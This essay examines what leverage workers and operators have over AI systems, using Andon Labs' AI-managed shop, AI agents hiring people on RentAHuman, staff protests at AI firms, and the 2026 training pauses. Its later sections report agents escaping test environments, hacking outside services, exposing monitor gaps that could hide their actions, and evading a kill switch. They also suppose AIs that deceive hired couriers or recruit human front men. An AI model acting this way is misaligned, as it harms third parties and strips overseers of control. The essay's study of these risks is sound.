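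The shop spends more than it earns. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that Andon Labs pays $7,500 a month in rent, and that Luna estimates the shop must take in about $500 a day to break even. When a reporter from SFGate visited in September, there were no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March 2026 to $61,186 five months later, according to TIME's reporting in Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*. At that rate, the rest would last about eight months, after which Luna could keep paying people only if Andon Labs gave it more money.

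*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) finds no clear purpose for Andon Labs' shop beyond marketing the start-up. This is a little harsh, since the company does publish its agents' failures, but it has an interest in making the story of Luna, the AI manager, a good one.

### The first dismissal

Luna's worst failures as a manager have involved keeping track of things. Around the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether anyone could come in.

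Luna also lost track of its own rules. Six days before hiring anyone, it wrote a staff handbook that called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and dismissal for further lateness. One worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late while working alone. According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals because the handbook had dropped out of its working memory.

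A member of Andon Labs' staff eventually told Luna to look for its policies. Luna first recommended a formal warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that the staff member then told Luna the worker had already had warnings. The staff member also asked Luna to consider whether the worker was really the right fit. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, admitted to TIME that this was a leading question. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out.

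Andon Labs announced this in August 2026 as the first known case of an AI boss firing a human. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that Luna was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, and that Andon Labs replayed the case with seven models and said most of them would have done the same. But people raised the question, supplied some of the facts and steered the answer, so the episode is weak evidence of how an AI would treat its staff with nobody guiding it.

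Luna's patience is weak evidence that its workers have leverage. Luna needed somebody to open the shop, and it put up with months of lateness. In July, when another employee opened 91 minutes late, it logged the matter as "no issue". But nothing in the published accounts suggests that Luna considered what would happen if it lost a worker. It mostly forgot about the lateness, so its workers would have no bargaining power if its memory improved. Petersson also told TIME that AI models are "increasingly being trained to be more ruthless", so the leniency may not last.

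The workers' main protection is their contract with Andon Labs, their legal employer. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by "For now." A separate program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the staff when Luna breaks a rule. Andon Labs could also overrule Luna if an employee objected to an order.

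Even so, Felix Carson, who still works at the shop, told TIME that having an AI boss was "nauseating" but that he was there because he needed work.

### The day the shop could not take money

In June 2026, two visitors from the psychiatry department of a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs at Andon Market. Customers there order by talking to Luna on a telephone, but Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not accept cash, a card or an online payment, because nobody had authorised staff to take money. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Luna sent contradictory instructions and payment links that failed, and the mugs arrived broken.

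Here the person depended on the AI. The employee surely knew how to take cash for a mug but lacked permission, which only Luna had. A business can therefore become unable to run without its AI long before its staff lose any skills, simply because of how someone set up the till.

This kind of dependence is also the easiest to remove. Andon Labs could do it within a day by giving the staff a cash box and a price list. A hospital or bank that had routed every approval through an AI would need much longer, and would have to identify those approvals. The employee at Andon Market lost nothing because the wages were guaranteed. The business lost the sale, which gave Andon Labs, the only party able to switch Luna off, a reason to keep it running.

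### Vending machines and a café

Andon Labs was already letting AI agents hire people on a small scale before the shop opened. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic put a Claude model called Claudius in charge of a vending business in Anthropic's office. Willison, in *Project Vend*, reproduces the instruction to make a profit and the warning that Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

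Claudius could search the web, set prices and talk to customers, but it could not stock its vending machine. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven such machines in offices, and its staff would restock them or do other physical jobs for a fee when an agent asked (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). Because the staff also operated the agents, they could rewrite an agent's instructions or unplug it, so refusing to restock a machine would have given them little extra leverage.

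Customers had a surprising amount of influence over Claudius and talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, Anthropic found that the agent had become much better at honest trade but was still easy to exploit because it too readily did what people asked. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal persuaded a similar agent to give away its whole stock, including a PlayStation.

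These people kept asking for what they wanted and withheld nothing. Steering an AI this way doesn't require it to depend on people, and at present it works fairly well. But it relies on a flaw that AI companies are trying to fix, and a misaligned AI pursuing its own goal might be pleasant to its customers without giving in to them.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an AI agent called Mona, which advertised for baristas, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the baristas replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

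The baristas changed what the AI did because they knew something about ovens that it did not. An AI that manages a kitchen remotely must rely on its workers for much of its information, and they could take advantage of this by lying. For example, a barista who disliked poaching eggs could falsely claim that they explode. Cameras would make such lies harder to get away with, and Luna already has some in its shop.

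### A website for hiring people by software

RentAHuman works more like a noticeboard than an employer. Someone posts a task and a price, people apply, and the site holds the money until the task is done. Customers can post tasks on the website themselves or have a program do it. One way for a program to post is through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. An AI agent connected this way can post a job as easily as it can search the web.

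*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 job postings publicly visible on the site on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after it opened. One posting can seek many people, for example 500 to follow the same social media account, and the 303 postings offered 12,049 places in total. The median pay was $25 per person, and more than a third of the postings paid less than $10.

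Applicants far outnumbered jobs. The site claimed 539,000 registered workers, about 45 for every place. Mehta and Deshkumar give the number of applications as 50,953 in one part of the paper and 29,953 in another, which is either 4.2 or 2.5 per place.

Almost none of these people got work. The paper's claim that 97.4% of postings were at least partly filled must be a mistake, because its own table lists 168 of the 303 postings as still open and another 50 as cancelled. The percentage is based on a count of 295, which seems to be the number of places filled, or about 2.4% of those on offer. A different table implies that only 0.8% were filled. On any of these figures, fewer than one application in 100 led to a job.

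Some people may have worked without pay. One of the two researchers applied to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 had no places filled. The customers may have given up, or they may have closed the postings after applicants had done the work and could no longer withhold it.

More than nine in ten postings allowed people to work from anywhere, even though the site advertises people who can do physical work for AI systems. Much of the demand was for the standing of a person, which software also lacks. Websites let people open accounts but try to block programs, and a librarian will answer questions from a human caller. In these cases, AI systems depend on people because of rules that other people set. Such rules could preserve some dependence even after robots can do physical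 work, but only if nobody will let an AI system use their name for $25.

Some postings were plainly abusive, including requests for help with fraud, impersonation and fake popularity on social media. The researchers' wider category of security-relevant postings also includes milder ones, such as a request to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona with a cold soft drink, so treating the whole category as criminal would overstate how much crime was on the site.

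### How many of the customers are AI agents

Of the 303 postings, 99 (32.7%) came from programs. But anyone can write a program that posts a job or tell a chatbot to post one. Mehta and Deshkumar say that a posting from a program does not prove that an AI decided to make it. They also note that the true share of automated postings may be higher, because a program could use the ordinary website and pass for a person.

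The evidence of automation is good. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, one of which was "Claude". Another system asked people to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to an address that only software would use. No human seems to have read the replies. But a person could have set up the whole library system in an afternoon and decided exactly what it would ask.

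A few postings look more like an agent's own idea. One, which drew 31 applications, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." Luna also put a body first on its list of what it lacks, so language models evidently tend to write this kind of thing, but a person might also write it as a joke. The postings alone don't show whose idea it was.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried to settle it by looking for work on the site in February 2026. No agent hired him, either at $20 an hour or when he lowered his rate to $5. He applied for a job delivering flowers to Anthropic's office and found that it was publicity for an AI start-up. When he stopped replying, the agent messaged him repeatedly and mentioned that it had come up with the idea with its human. Another job, putting up flyers, fell through after he had set off to collect them. He earned nothing, and he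 kept finding that people with something to promote were behind the tasks he looked into.

Demand from programs also faded quickly. Five accounts made about half of the automated postings, and the automated share fell to 24.3% after the launch week. So in early 2026, probably very few AI agents, perhaps a handful, had decided on their own to hire a human on RentAHuman. Thousands of people were available for agents to hire, and agents have become much more capable since then.

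### The five conditions in practice

| Condition | Staff at Andon Market | Workers on RentAHuman |
|---|---|---|
| The AI needs the work | The shop does, but Luna would run without it | Sometimes, for a single task |
| It cannot get the work elsewhere | No: about 20 interviews for two jobs | No: a median of 29 applications per posting |
| They know whom it serves | Yes, once they have started | Rarely |
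| Enough of them can refuse together | Yes, they share one shop | No, the postings cover 46 countries |
| They can refuse in time, at a cost they will bear | In time, but they need the wages | Refusing costs little, but someone else soon does the job |

The second condition fails most clearly. Suppose 29 people apply to a posting for one person, and each has a 90% chance of refusing once they learn what the job is for. If they decide independently, the customer still has about a 95% chance of finding someone willing. If each applicant's chance of refusing is 95%, the customer's chance is about 77%.

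The third condition fails on RentAHuman partly because of how the site labels its customers. It marked 300 of the 303 postings as coming from a human, including all 99 that came from programs. Customers can also change their names at any time. Even an accurate label would not state the purpose of the task. The people who telephoned the library knew what they were asking but not who wanted the answer.

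Andon Market's staff are in a much better position to refuse together. They could close the shop today by going home, and everyone involved would understand why. But Andon Labs could then hire replacements, put its own people behind the counter or end the experiment.

### When an AI hires someone to break the law

Suppose a company tells its AI agent to recover some lost data. The agent works out that a copy is on a hard drive in another firm's office, so it hires a courier to fetch the drive and tells her that the owner has agreed. She believes the agent and collects the drive.

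The courier has probably committed no crime, because theft requires dishonesty. Criminal law has long treated someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime as guilty, as if they had done it themselves. A poisoner who gets an unwitting nurse to deliver the dose is one example. But here the AI deceived the courier, and no legal system treats an AI as a person it can charge. The company's managers asked only for their data. Unless they knew what the agent was likely to do, or were reckless in a way that the law punishes, perhaps nobody is guilty of the theft.

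If the courier suspects the truth, she faces more legal risk than the AI. Courts in many countries treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it. If she knowingly agreed to steal the drive, she would be guilty of theft. A conspiracy charge might fail, though, because conspiracy normally requires an agreement with another person. She also could not sue for her fee, because courts do not enforce contracts to commit crimes.

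The law on compensation leaves a smaller gap. Nearly every American state has a statute under which software can make a binding contract for the person using it, even if nobody reviewed the terms. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from using the defense in civil cases that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

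All of these rules assume that there is a company to sue, so they would work against Andon Labs. If an AI had copied itself to rented computers and was paying people in cryptocurrency, there would be no one to sue, at least until somebody worked out who had built it or let it escape.

Such an AI has a harder time hiring formal employees. The IRS, for example, issues an employer identification number only to an organisation that names an individual as responsible for it, so an AI that wanted payroll staff would need a human to sign. But it could hire freelancers for single jobs without a human signatory. Freelancers have the least leverage of any workers, so a misaligned AI has a legal reason to prefer them.

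### What hiring sites could change

Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, such as flagging requests for account creation or for contact outside the site. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 postings, with only one false alarm. The rules would do worse in practice, because the researchers wrote them after classifying the postings, and customers would soon learn which words to avoid. But the site apparently did no screening, so even weak rules would have caught the crudest requests.

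Screening postings one at a time cannot catch a harmful job that an AI has split into harmless parts. The site is better placed than any worker to spot the pattern, because it sees everything a customer posts. It can easily notice twenty jobs posted 28 seconds apart, or requests from one account for a van, a uniform and a photograph of a loading bay. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest limits on how fast a customer can post, and human approval for risky jobs. A customer could still spread the parts over several accounts, so identity checks matter too. If every account had to belong to a real person or company, spreading a job across accounts would take several willing people or several false identities.

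Disclosure would help workers more directly. The researchers want the site to state correctly whether a program posted the job. They also want it to stop customers from cancelling payment once applicants have done the work. The European Union's AI Act more broadly requires companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. California's older law on bots concerns deception in sales and elections, and may not cover a job interview like Luna's.

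Labeling a job only as "posted by an AI" would probably change little. In the experiment with disappearing coins, people followed a harmless rule from ChatGPT as readily as one from another person. Workers would learn more if the post also named whoever is responsible for the agent and explained the job's purpose, though an AI could lie about the purpose.

Workers could also share information about the customers who hire them. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, people do small online tasks for pay, and for years they had no way to warn each other about bad customers. In 2008 two researchers, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, built Turkopticon, a browser add-on that shows workers' reviews of each customer beside the customer's tasks. A worker who had been cheated could use it to deter many others from working for the same customer, though it did not give workers the power to strike. An AI that messages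 each helper privately can keep them from learning that someone else has refused a task, and a similar tool for AI customers would spread that news.

These measures would restore some of the third condition and a little of the fourth. They would do almost nothing about the second, because just as many people would apply for the work. They would also apply only on sites that adopted them. Luna found its staff and painters through Indeed and Yelp, which nobody designed for AI customers. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced that it was opening up its own platform. Other businesses may then run agents like Luna and employ the workers less carefully.

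An AI could avoid having its own identity checked by hiring one person as a front man, as the AI Wintermute does in the novel *Neuromancer*. He would open the accounts, sign the forms and recruit everyone else, and he would pass every identity check because he is a real person with a valid passport.

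## Cases in which AI companies' workers and operators withheld cooperation

A person with a passport could pass a hiring site's identity checks on an AI's behalf, but could not stop the AI's operators from switching it off. Operators and their staff seem best placed to refuse cooperation, since they know which AI they serve and can act within minutes. They have refused, or threatened to, several times since 2018.

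In most of these cases, people were trying to change what a company did, and such a protest can succeed without affecting an AI. Managers want income, a good reputation and talented engineers, and staff can threaten all of these. A misaligned AI might not care about any of them. Leverage over a company gives staff leverage over its AI only if the company still controls the AI and managers respond by changing or stopping it.

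### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Most employees heard about it in early 2018, after a few colleagues objected and the story reached the press. About 4,000 employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned.

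That June, managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that broke international norms. One employee in twenty was probably enough because the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, a trivial sum for Google, while the AI researchers it risked losing were scarce and could easily find other jobs.

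However, other companies, including Palantir, took over the work, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's contract for Maven software to about $1.3 billion. Google's staff changed their employer's conduct but did little to stop the programme they objected to.

In February 2025 Google also removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and two executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. The influence of Google's staff had been almost the only thing holding it to the pledge, and that influence had weakened by then. In April 2024 the company had dismissed about 50 people, by the protesters' count, over sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

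### The threat to leave OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered Altman a job and said it would hire anyone who followed him. By Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. On Tuesday night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a mostly new board.

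The staff met all five conditions for leverage over the company. OpenAI needed them and could not replace nine-tenths of its workforce in a week. They knew whom they worked for, and each could see that nearly everyone else had signed. Because of Microsoft's offer, they would lose little by leaving. Many also had a financial stake in the outcome, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

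OpenAI's staff used this leverage to overturn a decision by the board, whose job was to restrain the company. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and most of its members had no shares to protect. According to the staff's letter, the directors had told managers that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The board had not accused any AI of misbehaving, so the staff were not protecting a dangerous system. But staff who own shares in their company and are proud of the AI they built might well defend it if it were misaligned, without any prompting from it. In *AI 2027*, employees' protests likewise keep the chief executive of the fictional OpenBrain in his job.

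### A letter asking for brakes

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and soon had 1,171. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

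The letter's signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, after which the technology could improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow progress across the industry. ABC11's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), slightly overstated their request, since they asked for the means to slow down and did not say that anyone should use them yet.

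Nobody who signed threatened to stop working. According to the letter, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If so, a strike at one company might achieve little, because it would mostly help competitors. Pachocki and Kaplan help run the companies they were asking the government to help slow, so managers' resistance to slowing down cannot be the whole problem.

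The letter may still have made a joint refusal slightly easier. People who would refuse only if others did must first learn that those others exist. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helps make the possible need for coordination common knowledge. An engineer worried about her work now knows that more than a thousand people in the industry share some of her concern, though not how many of them would walk out.

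It is hard to tell what else the letter has achieved. *AI #188*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that in September the heads of several large technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, which also cleared them to meet and agree on safety standards. Around the start of December, thezvi's *AI #197* reported that OpenAI had since published figures on how well its underlying models predict text and suggested using this measure to help pace progress. Both steps resemble what the letter's signatories wanted, but neither post credits the letter. The companies had other reasons to act, because several of their models had by then broken into other organisations' computers.

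Signing a letter alongside the chief scientist is one of the safer ways to object. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

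The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and grew out of the team behind the TaskRabbit experiment. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but didn't tell him what he had done wrong. He believes he was really fired for repeatedly warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

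Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But Wang said the message to remaining staff was that "you could be next", and staff who believe her will see speaking up as riskier, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

### Kenyan data workers

Data workers label and check the material that companies use to train AI, for example by drawing boxes around objects in photographs or correcting a chatbot's answers. In early 2025, some of them founded the Data Labelers Association in Kenya. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) lists what the association's president, Joan Kinyua, wants: clear contracts, pay that reflects the difficulty of the work, mental health support, a way to complain and a say in decisions. It reports no concessions from the companies.

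Their greatest difficulty is that the companies recruit so many people. Ephantus Kanyugi, another of the founders, has worked as a trainer for labelling platforms. He says one recruitment drive had more than 100 trainers in Kenya alone, each of whom needed 100 recruits a week. Perhaps 10% stayed, which would still mean about 1,000 new workers a week. At that rate, the drive would replace 5,000 strikers in five weeks without any extra recruiting.

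Some companies already have more workers than they have tasks for. Mindrift, which recruits people to correct AI models' answers, advertised over 5,770 jobs in about four months of 2025, and workers there describe waiting weeks or months for a task. Many of the advertisements are for specialists, who ought to be harder to replace, but Kinyua says someone with a PhD earns the same as everyone else.

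Data workers may also not know whose AI they are helping to build. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) found that many companies treat their suppliers' identities as a strategic secret. The paper identifies openings for resistance where the supply chain depends on a handful of companies, as in chipmaking. Labelling is far less concentrated, since anyone with a computer and some training can do much of it.

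Even if every data worker refused to work, the models already in use would keep running. A strike could only delay or weaken later models, and it would have less effect as companies used AI to label more of the data. Data workers could probably do more harm by deliberately mislabelling data, but this would be sabotage and could make an AI more dangerous.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on the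 latest models it intended to release. OpenAI was also cautious because of early signs that its next model, Astra, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks.

Smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

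On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI paused training again, this time for all of its most capable models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the public learned of this on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed in the September escape, though OpenAI says it contained the incident.

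OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training.

The repairs may not have been complete. In October, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

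OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. If so, staff helped keep the model from the public just by telling their managers what was wrong with it, within days of OpenAI dismissing three of their colleagues. About two months later, thezvi described its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the latest frontier model.

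Anthropic's first pause also followed incidents. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, the company announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause and said that no incident had caused it. The company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if safety work was going badly. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop later ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of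 advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, although it had continued to release them in recent months.

In 2026, the operators of some of the world's most capable AI systems could still stop much of their own work, and they did so without help from grid engineers or chipmakers. OpenAI did it twice in three months. This is the best evidence that any group of people has leverage over advanced AI.

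These cases are weaker evidence that workers and operators would stop a dangerous AI in time. Apart from Anthropic's delay in November, the pauses came after agents had hacked other companies or escaped onto the internet. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI's pauses also covered training and internal use, which are much easier to interrupt than a service used by millions of people. Operators could not pause an AI running on computers outside their control, though it would still need supply-chain workers.

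### Why an off switch may go unused

Stopping an AI immediately costs its operator money, while much of the harm from leaving it running may fall on other people. Suppose that shutting down a model for ten days would cost a company $1 billion. Its engineers think that if the model stays on, there is a 5% chance it will do $50 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay only $5 billion. The expected damage is $2.5 billion, so society would gain from the shutdown. But the company's own expected loss is only $250 million, so it would expect to save $750 million by leaving the model on.

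OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research, and Amodei described Anthropic's delays as costly too. But Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and it now has to answer to many more investors. Its 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei had recommended. UNN sees this as a sign that AI companies are under pressure to release models quickly.

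Competition makes stopping even harder. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, so a delay as long as Anthropic's would use up about two-thirds of its lead. Amodei argues that halting AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A company that thinks this way may be very reluctant to pause for years over an uncertain problem, even though it will pause for weeks to fix a known one.

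Customers may also object. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it introduced a newer one. So many people complained that OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. Some of them had come to think of the old model as a friend. These customers still had a capable chatbot after losing the one they were used to. A hospital or bank that had built its daily work around a model would object much more strongly.

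Operators cannot switch off a dangerous AI if they do not know that it is dangerous. In July, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May 2026 during a test of its hacking abilities, but the public found out only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it runs and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems for closer examination. If these systems find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they page OpenAI's staff. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the rule is to pause the activity. This is a good rule because it makes stopping the default when people are unsure. However, monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power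 a model uses.

False alarms could weaken the staff's response to real danger. Suppose agents perform a million tasks a day, one of which is truly dangerous, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless task in every 10,000. Staff would get about 100 false alarms for each real one. They would probably stop treating each alarm as an emergency, and managers would ask why the training runs kept stopping.

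### AI that does the staff's work

The staff's threat to leave OpenAI in 2023 was frightening because the company would have been worth very little without them. AI companies may soon be less vulnerable to such threats. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

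Both figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in making Claude look capable, and it used its own models to judge which work Claude led. Work that Claude "led" includes work that people supervised. Code is also an imperfect measure, because people may still decide what Claude writes and whether to accept it. Somewhat more independent evidence comes from METR. According to UNN, a METR study published in November found that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

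If these trends continue, a walkout will gradually become less of a threat, because the AI that staff work on will be able to do more of their jobs. A company whose AI could keep most of its research going for three months would have time to hire new people, so a board that received a letter like the one sent to OpenAI's board might simply wait.

Staff might gain leverage at first. If AI wrote almost all the code and 50 people made the decisions it could not yet make, a walkout by those 50 might halt the work as effectively as the walkout threatened by 700 in 2023 would have, and it would be easier to organize. But a company could also choose 50 people for their loyalty and pay them enormous sums to stay, which it could hardly do with a whole workforce.

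People who oversee AI may also become worse at overseeing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what it is doing, so they are less ready to take over when it fails. AI agents make this worse by producing long records of their reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them.

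Overseers look for shortcuts. Some experienced programmers assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that its code is correct because it passes the tests. People who have to approve one action after another stop paying close attention. This may also harm later models, because companies train models on people's feedback, and careless feedback could teach a model to do things that a more attentive person would have rejected.

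Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from people who use AI to write or program, and it does not directly show that anyone has become worse at deciding when to shut an AI down. OpenAI's staff also do not need full understanding to follow its 30-minute rule, since they can stop a system without knowing exactly what it is doing. But they depend on other AI systems to alert them when something is wrong, and OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon.

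Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers before they tire, building pauses into agents' work to give people time to think, and having people keep practising the skills they are supposed to check. These measures make agents slower and more expensive to use, so the companies competing hardest have the most reason to skip them.
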